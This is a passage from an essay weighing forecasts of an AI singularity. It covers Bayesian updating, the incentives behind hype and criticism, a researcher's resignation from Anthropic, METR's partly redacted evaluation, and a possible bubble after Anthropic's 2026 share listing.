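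Brooks has been less reliable on the AI business. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024), he warned in January 2024 that another "AI winter", a collapse of interest and funding, might come soon. OpenAI's revenue then more than tripled between 2024 and 2025. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, Brooks argues that people go wrong by jumping between the different speeds at which technologies develop and spread. His record fits this, since he has been more accurate about how slowly machines enter streets and homes than about how quickly software improves.

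### Where each side starts

Track records can't settle the argument alone, because people also disagree about how likely a singularity was before this evidence came in. Williams starts from the principle that crazy things rarely happen. One could roughly estimate how rarely by counting the changes in the last 10,000 years that compare with what believers expect. Farming and industry are perhaps the only two, which makes two in a thousand decades, or a 0.2% chance for a decade picked at random.

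Believers reply that this is not a random decade. Hanson has argued from the dates of earlier economic revolutions that the world is due for another. Armstrong and Sotala test such a model by imagining that history had gone slightly differently. If the Industrial Revolution depended on a fluke, for example, its date can't be part of a regular pattern. They report that Hanson's model conflicts with many plausible assumptions like this one. Moore's law, by contrast, seems to need only a market economy and no major catastrophe. A current trend is therefore a firmer starting point than a pattern drawn from a few revolutions, though trends in chips or test scores don't measure how society changes.

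Bayes' rule shows how much the starting point matters. It says that

new odds = old odds × how many times likelier the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false

Suppose the evidence is ten times more likely if an intelligence explosion is coming than if it isn't. A sceptic who starts at 1% has odds of 1 to 99, which the evidence raises to 10 to 99, or about 9%. A believer who starts at 20% has odds of 1 to 4, which rise to 10 to 4, or about 71%. Both have reasoned correctly from the same evidence, but they still disagree about whether an explosion is likely. The table also shows the results for weaker and stronger evidence.

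| Starting probability | Evidence 2 times likelier | 10 times likelier | 100 times likelier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 9% | 50% |
| 20% | 33% | 71% | 96% |

The two people may also disagree about which column applies. High benchmark scores are weak evidence, because *AI as Normal Technology* also treats them as quite possible. Signs that AI is speeding up AI research are stronger evidence, because a gradual path doesn't require such a speedup.

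It is easy to count the same evidence twice. Multiplying the probabilities in the tournament table makes the four AI results about 65 times more likely under the experts' forecasts than under the superforecasters'. But multiplying assumes the results were independent, and rapid progress in language models drove most or all of them. The Olympiad result alone gives a ratio of less than four. Similarly, a believer who starts at 20% because AI has improved so quickly can't count that improvement again as new evidence, and a sceptic who starts at 1% because of all the failed predictions since 1957 can't count those failures again.

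### Whether good benchmark forecasts carry over to society

In the 2025 survey of 421 people, the median forecasts of benchmark scores were mostly close. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40% and the best score was 40.7%, but the forecast for a cybersecurity test was 20 points too low. Half of the respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. According to Epoch AI, their forecasts were about as accurate as those of people who expected such machines later.

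Accurate forecasts of benchmark scores are weak evidence that human-level AI will arrive early. Two people can agree about next year's scores and disagree by decades about human-level AI if one of them thinks the tests have little to do with real work. At the end of 2025, the best AI score on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning problems, was above the level of human experts. But the problems are tidy and give quick feedback, unlike research in a company with millions of lines of code.

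The same forecasters were less accurate about the world outside the tests, and they erred in both directions. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined revenue of $16 billion a year by the end of 2025, but the figure was $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did. The revenue result counts against the idea that people who believe in fast progress always exaggerate its effects. But the second result suggests that a company can double its sales without society changing much.

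Cotra suggests that success on long tasks might matter more than it seems, because most projects consist of shorter tasks rather than a single year-long one. AI that reliably did two weeks' work might therefore handle projects of any size, with some agents dividing up the work and others carrying it out. She doubts this will fully work, because dividing a six-month project into clean pieces might itself take two months. If it did work, a correct forecast of time horizons would help a lot in predicting what companies could automate, but not how soon hospitals or governments would change.

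Forecasting skill is also hard to carry over to the singularity because, as Armstrong and Sotala point out, experts do best at repeated tasks where they soon learn whether they were right. Someone who forecasts test scores gets an answer within a year and can improve, but nobody has had that practice with a singularity. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on short-term questions and their estimates of long-term risks, so identifying the best short-term forecasters would not have helped anyone decide which long-term view to believe.

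More of the tournament's questions can be scored in 2030. One is whether Bostrom will have affirmed that AGI exists, which superforecasters gave a 1% chance and experts 9%. Other questions come closer to testing who can forecast social change, such as how many people in rich countries are in the labour force and how much of US output comes from software and information services.

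## How money, publicity and group loyalty affect the estimates

Nobody can check a forecast of the singularity yet, so forecasters lose little by being wrong and may gain a lot by giving a particular answer. The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive and six co-founders own shares worth nearly $150 billion at the company's November listing price. A 10% fall in that price would cost them about $15 billion. Critics, rival investors and governments have interests too, though most have less money at stake.

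### How promises help to make themselves true

The *sociology of expectations* studies how people make and spread promises about new technology. In *A Sociology of Expectations*, Brown and Michael (2003) argue that promises give many scientific ventures their momentum, especially before they have a product to prove their worth. In *The sociology of expectations in science and technology*, Borup, Brown and colleagues (2006) argue that expectations help shape a technology by attracting money and allies and influencing what researchers work on.

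Suppose a company promises investors a model twice as capable within a year. The work would take three years without their money and takes eighteen months with it. The promise was false, but the money it raised halved the time, and the new model makes the next promise easier to believe. Similarly, Moore's law lasted partly because chipmakers treated it as a timetable and spent what they needed to keep up with rivals doing the same.

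A laboratory head who tells investors to expect slow progress may also lose money and staff to a rival who promises fast progress, even if both privately expect the same thing. James O'Sullivan, who lectures in digital humanities at University College Cork, adds that researchers who might have tried other kinds of AI join the companies that build large language models. He concludes in *The Politics Of Superintelligence* that alternatives to the predicted future become less likely because the prediction attracted the resources.

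Enthusiastic investors pay for chips, staff and experiments, which increases research effort but doesn't change how much harder each new idea is to find than the last. People who believe in a singularity could therefore bring human-level AI forward by years without making an intelligence explosion afterwards much more likely.

### The hype cycle

Since 1995, the consultancy Gartner has published a simple picture of hype. A new technology attracts attention, climbs to a "peak of inflated expectations", falls into a "trough of disillusionment" and then rises slowly to a plateau where people use it productively.

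Some technologies do follow this pattern. Nik Brown describes biotechnology as swinging between hype and disappointment, though he admits that the picture may be exaggerated. It is less clear whether the pattern is general, a question already raised in a 2003 workshop session listed by the University of York. In 2016 the investor Michael Mullany reviewed Gartner's yearly charts and counted more than 200 technologies. About 50 appeared only once, and only a handful moved along the curve roughly as predicted. In 2013 Harro van Lente and colleagues compared internet telephony, gene therapy and high-temperature superconductors, and found that the hype around each took a different shape.

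The curve is also easy to fit to events after they happen. For AI, the trough could be the funding collapse of the 1970s, the one of the late 1980s, the reception of GPT-5 in August 2025 or the fall in share prices in November 2026. Anyone who says AI is "at the peak" is predicting a disappointment and needs a reason other than the curve.

### The charge that the story serves its tellers

In a December 2025 essay in the magazine *Noema*, O'Sullivan treats warnings about superintelligence as a claim to power. If an executive says that AI could destroy humanity and that a responsible company must therefore build it first, he has grounds to raise enormous sums, hurry and ask the public to leave the decisions to him. O'Sullivan thinks a date five to twenty years away suits this purpose well, since it is near enough to justify investment but too far off to hold the forecaster to account.

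O'Sullivan's best evidence comes from OpenAI. In November 2023 its board dismissed Sam Altman over concerns about his candour. Staff threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and Altman returned while board members resigned. He concludes that the company's mission had always been about profit. The episode shows that a board with a duty to humanity couldn't overrule the company's main funder and its staff, but it doesn't show that nobody believed in the mission. The same people could have wanted both the money and the safe outcome.

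Other critics attack the idea's origins and vocabulary. In *The AI Con* (2025), the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argue that "artificial intelligence" is largely a marketing term for unrelated kinds of automation, and that people who promise utopia and people who warn of extinction advertise the same product. In 2024, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres traced the pursuit of AGI to overlapping movements, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism, which they connect to twentieth-century eugenics. In *Up/Down Politics and Techno-Human Relations*, Thomas similarly traces today's techno-utopian politics to early transhumanism.

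Where an idea came from is weak evidence about whether it is true, but Gebru and Torres also make an argument that doesn't depend on that history. Engineers test a product against the job it is meant to do, and nobody can specify the job of a machine that is supposed to do everything. This is a serious problem for any company that says it will prove AGI safe before releasing it.

The historian of technology Lee Vinsel coined "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a seller's claims and presents them as dangers. In *You're Doing It Wrong* (2021), he welcomed most of the growing literature on technology's problems but objected to this fault. In *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug*, Belshaw relays the writer Cory Doctorow's example that people who warn that Meta can control minds are repeating the sort of thing Meta would like investors to believe about its advertising.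 Similarly, a campaigner who says AI will replace every lawyer by 2028 may help an AI company sell to law firms. The term fits a critic whose only evidence is the seller's word, but not METR, which runs its own tests.

All these critics worry that talk of the singularity distracts people from present harm. O'Sullivan's examples include software that dictates warehouse workers' movements, and psychological trauma among content moderators. Jack Stilgoe of University College London, quoted in Prospect, fears that people who regulate for a future fantasy will "lose sight of where the real power lies". ITWeb adds that the industry first asked for money by promising that AI would bring abundance, and now asks for more by citing the dangers. This is a strong objection to how governments and journalists divide their attention, but it provides little evidence about how likely a singularity is. A government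 could also regulate warehouse software and dangerous models at the same time.

The critics also disagree about what the companies want. O'Sullivan thinks the story helps them avoid regulation. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House AI czar, thinks it helps them get regulation that smaller rivals can't afford. *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), an openly partisan article from Freedom Bunker, reports that Sacks accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture" based on fear-mongering in October 2025, and compared a proposed regulator to the queue at a vehicle-licensing office in August 2026. Each critic may be right about some companies, but we can't predict what a company will do next from a motive that could explain both seeking rules and avoiding them.

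### The comparison with prophecy

O'Sullivan calls the heads of AI companies prophets. He also compares the early writing on superintelligence to medieval theology, and thinks that writing was brilliant but cut off from real AI systems. The religious comparison has some merit, since religious prophecies and singularity forecasts both describe a coming break in history that a few people see in time, with paradise or destruction to follow, and both have persisted despite many missed dates.

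Armstrong and Sotala's data count against one version of the comparison, since few forecasters expected human-level AI to arrive just in time to save them. The data also count against O'Sullivan's suspicion about convenient dates, because forecasters were predicting human-level AI in about twenty years long before anyone could buy shares in a company promising it.

The better forecasters also differ from prophets in saying what would change their minds. In 2025 the AI Futures Project moved its dates later, and in 2026 it moved them earlier, each time giving numbers that others could check. The comparison with prophecy fits much better for people who announce that the singularity has arrived without saying what it is.

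O'Sullivan concedes that the abstract reasoning clarified questions about control and long-term risk that later proved useful for policy. He is less careful about the history. He writes that von Neumann spoke of machines improving their own design, but Ulam's recollection doesn't mention such machines. Anyone who cites Ulam's recollection to show that the idea began with Cold War strategists is relying on a later interpretation of it.

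### What a motive can show

A statement is weaker evidence when the speaker has a motive to make it whether or not it is true, and Bayes' rule shows by how much. Suppose a company head would announce that superintelligence is near 90% of the time if it were near, and 60% of the time if it weren't, because the announcement attracts investors. The announcement is then only 1.5 times as likely if superintelligence is near as if it isn't. A listener who had put the chance that it is near at 20% should raise that estimate to 27%. If the speaker had nothing to gain and would make the announcement falsely only 10% of the time, the listener should raise the estimate to 69%.

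The listener's estimate should not *fall* in either case. A lower estimate would make sense only if company heads were more likely to announce superintelligence when it was far away than when it was near. Sacks can therefore reasonably discount what Amodei says about danger, but his suspicion is no reason to think the danger is small. When he first raised that suspicion, on a podcast in May 2025, he called superintelligence beyond human control a legitimate worry that companies were exaggerating.

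Many believers have no financial stake in the companies' success. Most of the researchers who gave the intelligence explosion about even odds in the AI Impacts surveys don't work at the leading companies, and Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak more freely. Group loyalty may also affect estimates. O'Sullivan points out that philanthropists connected with effective altruism have paid for much of the research on AI safety, and that the movement encourages its members to take jobs in government and at the main AI companies. People in such a group read the same forecasts, hire one another and may find it awkward to dissent.

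The main effect of group loyalty is probably to make agreement less informative. The average of ten forecasts is as informative as ten independent opinions if the forecasters' errors are independent, but only as informative as about 1.2 if each pair's errors have a correlation of 0.8. Hinton's repetition of Christiano's dates shows how errors can become correlated without dishonesty. The same calculation applies to critics who mostly cite one another.

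The view that warnings are marketing is hardest to defend when a company asks everybody to slow down. Amodei did this in September 2026, and some executives and investors replied that rules would protect the largest companies from competition, according to The Indian Express' *The AI safety debate*. In *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, the blogger Trent (2026) wrote that existential risk *is* Anthropic's marketing department. Business Standard's *Pacing the AI frontier* (2026) found it hard to see the calls for restraint as much more than a performance, given how much the companies were borrowing.

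A company that wants a moat should ask for rules that fall mostly on others, while a sincere one should also accept limits on itself before its rivals do. There is some evidence of sincerity. OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run, and both OpenAI and Anthropic promised outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have. But METR found that Anthropic was speeding up in the same weeks that Amodei was asking the industry to slow down. He might answer that no company can risk slowing down alone, but a company that only wanted good publicity would say that too.

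Warnings also create legal risk, which makes them less useful as marketing. Moran (2026) reports in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* that a coalition of advocacy groups is suing Anthropic and other developers, alleging that they knowingly built models capable of catastrophic harm. Any public statement by an executive about catastrophe could help the plaintiffs.

### Reasons to dismiss the singularity

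People who call the singularity overhyped have incentives as well, and most groups have reasons to lean in both directions.

| Group | Reasons to exaggerate | Reasons to play down |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies | Investment, recruits, influence over rules | Lawsuits, regulation, alarmed customers |
| Chipmakers | Higher orders | A slowdown would cut orders |
| Safety researchers | Funding, standing among colleagues | Continued access to the companies |
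| Critics and journalists | Alarming stories find readers | A reputation for seeing through hype |
| Governments | Money and support for a national race | Blame for a false alarm |

Dismissing hype can be enjoyable because, as The New Inquiry's *Notes on "Notes on Hype"* argues, hype depends on an imagined gullible believer who lets everyone else feel clever for not being taken in. Powers (2012) found that people were already applying the word "hype" to almost any kind of anticipation, nearly by reflex. Critics also compete for attention. Tow Center's *Traps of Styles and Tactics* reports complaints that the technology critic Evgeny Morozov provoked people into answering him publicly by distorting their arguments. According to NEPC's *Start Where the Pain Is*, Vinsel, a critic himself, complains that academics who denounce technology's harms often study the latest hyped invention instead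 of the older ones that are hurting people now.

Some doubters have money at stake. LeCun has founded a company on the belief that language models are the wrong path, so he gains if investors agree with him. Jensen Huang, who opposed a slowdown, runs Nvidia, which sells the chips that a slowdown would leave unsold. Sacks invests in start-ups, which would spend a larger share of their income than Anthropic on complying with new rules. As with Amodei, having a financial interest doesn't make them wrong.

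Institutions may give too few warnings because their officials want to protect their careers. If a false alarm would hurt an official's career as much as a missed danger would, the official will give a warning only if the danger is more likely than not. But if missing the danger would harm the public 99 times as much as a false alarm, the public should want a warning as soon as the chance passes 1%. Officials are even less likely to speak up when everyone else is silent, because nobody will single them out for a mistake that everyone made.

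Successful precautions can also make a real risk look exaggerated. ITWeb uses the fear that computers would fail on 1 January 2000 as an example of apocalyptic language about a repairable fault, but acknowledges that the repairs took substantial work. People who saw only the quiet New Year could easily conclude that little had needed repair.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon, a researcher, left Anthropic in September 2026. He wrote that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, supported him and put the risk at more than 10% over ten years. Hinton then told the BBC's *Newsnight* that this figure was "not unreasonable".

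Some of the press thought this had gone too smoothly. Prospect complained that journalists hardly questioned where such claims came from, and quoted Bender's objection that they believe the industry's boosters and doomers uncritically but put its critics in a "sceptics box". Shultz (2026), in *The AI Industry and Its Allies Aren’t Serious About Slowing Down*, saw a mix of competing interests, legitimate worries and hubris. Savage Minds' *Counterfeit Righteousness* suspected coordination because Amodei's essay appeared a few days after the resignation.

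The timing is weak evidence for that. Business Standard, which was just as suspicious of the companies, thought their leaders were *reacting* to a debate that Coxon started, which would produce the same timing. Coxon denied that the fear was a marketing stunt and said that senior people expressed it more strongly in private. NDTV reported that he left before his shares vested, a large sacrifice at a company about to be worth more than a trillion dollars.

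That sacrifice is good evidence that he meant what he said, but much weaker evidence that he was right. He had spent more than three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, so he knew what his colleagues feared and how fast the models were improving. But he had no experience of what a superintelligence would do, because nobody has. Prospect is right that building a technology doesn't make someone an authority on its effects on society, although people who build it are likely to notice early when it starts improving faster.

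### Trusting evidence that a company has redacted

METR's report on Anthropic came out two weeks before the company's shares began trading. METR had sole control of its conclusions, but Anthropic controlled which evidence the public could see. According to ETV Bharat, METR wrote that the public must therefore rely on METR's judgement more than METR considers ideal.

The November redactions covered most of the key evidence, but redactions don't always matter that much. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and stated that, except where noted, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) also drew on private material, including five passages that Anthropic had left out of the public version of its own report.

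Anthropic had reasons both to welcome and to avoid a finding of rapid progress. Such a finding could impress investors, but it also brought the company closer to its own safety threshold and gave its opponents an argument for regulation. METR also concluded that Anthropic's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration, which would be odd if the company were inflating its progress before a share sale. Readers therefore can't tell from the timing alone which way the redactions might mislead.

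Readers have to treat METR's findings as something like expert testimony and decide how far to trust METR. It uses the companies' models for free and needs their permission to return, so it has some reason to stay on good terms with them. But it has also contradicted Anthropic in public, writing in May that the company's February report did not adequately support its conclusion. According to Brinsa, METR also disclosed that its own team wasn't unanimous in November, and that one Anthropic researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speed-up.

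All this makes the finding credible, though less so than one that outsiders could recalculate. Anthropic's stated fear of giving rivals a road map is a reason not to publish the evidence, but a second evaluator could still examine the same files under the same secrecy and report whether it agreed.

### Whether there is an investment bubble

Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each, and they reached $115.10 on their first day, 19 November. They fell to $73.85 on 25 November and rose to a record $122.18 on 3 December, according to CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades*. That is a rise of 65% in eight days. It is hard to think of any news about AI that week that could have improved its long-term prospects by so much.

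The whole sector had been falling. The Nasdaq index lost 10% in the week of the listing, its worst week since March 2020. NHPR's *The AI boom had a really bad week* (2026) attributes this to higher interest rates, the election of politicians who want to restrict data centres, and the resignation of Nvidia's chief executive. It adds that Nvidia owns shares in AI companies and lends them money, which they spend on its chips. The Standard's *Has AI's honeymoon ended on Wall Street?* (2026) quotes a European Central Bank report warning that circular links like these make the industry's debts harder to understand.

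There is a good case that at least part of the sector was a bubble. *The AI bubble has partially burst, but the major risk remains* (Fakti.bg, 2026) summarises a *Wall Street Journal* analysis which holds that a "mini-bubble" in data centres and their suppliers has already burst, but that nobody can tell yet whether a larger one surrounds AI as a whole. In *The AI crash is what the revolution needs*, Croucher (2026) thinks that investors were judging how companies pay for AI, not the technology itself.

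A share price depends on how good a company's technology is, but also on how much profit the company will keep, when the profit will arrive and what interest rate investors could earn elsewhere. A payment of $100 due in twenty years is worth about $38 today if the interest rate is 5%, and $31 if it is 6%, a fall of 17% with no change in the expected payment. If five companies build equally good AI and undercut one another, customers may gain enormously while shareholders lose money.

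A company can be overpriced even if most people underestimate its technology, as happened with internet companies in 2000. According to Moran, Anthropic's revenue rose from $2.5 billion in the first nine months of 2025 to $33.2 billion in the same months of 2026. That shows real demand, but it doesn't show that the company will earn enough to justify its price. High prices are equally poor evidence for a singularity. Investors could pay them because they expect a very profitable software business, and a real singularity might not reward shareholders if a government took over the company.

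A crash could still affect the dates by making computing power harder to pay for. CNA's *AI stock rout deepens, with Anthropic hitting $74* (2026) reports that the yield on one set of bonds from CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, rose to almost 18%. A company that has to borrow at such rates will build fewer data centres. Fakti.bg describes how this could spread, as weaker orders reduce suppliers' income and therefore their investment. Investors' doubts would then slow the technology down, reversing the process that made optimistic promises partly true.

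### How to test a claim

A claim is more convincing if the speaker has given something up for it. On the day of Anthropic's listing, Amodei promised to take as long as necessary over training and releasing AI systems, and not to bend to business or political pressure, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Making that promise required no sacrifice that day. MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Shares Gap Up*, an automated stock report, later said that he had put off training the company's next model by at least six weeks, to January. If that is right, the sacrifice is real but modest. A delay that let a competitor take the lead would be far more convincing. Doubters can also put something at stake, as Marcus did when he bet on what AI would be able to do.

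It also helps to know who has seen the data and who decided what to publish. A company's statement about itself is the weakest kind of evidence. An outside review with redactions is better, and it is stronger still if the reviewer says whether the redacted parts would change the conclusion, as METR did in its report on the four companies. Critics who say AI fails at some kind of work should likewise publish the tasks and name the model they used.

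A claim should have a date and a result that would count against it. One example is "a company will prefer automated researchers to its best staff by the end of 2027", provided somebody other than the forecaster decides whether it has happened. "Superintelligence is coming" and "the bubble will burst" have no deadline, so people can keep repeating them after any number of disappointments.

Readers can also test themselves by asking whether they would accept the same evidence for the opposite conclusion. In May, METR judged the risk from Anthropic's automated research to be very low, and in November it judged that AI had helped to double the company's pace. Both judgements relied partly on evidence that the public can't see. A reader who quotes one and dismisses the other as publicity should have a reason other than preferring the first conclusion.
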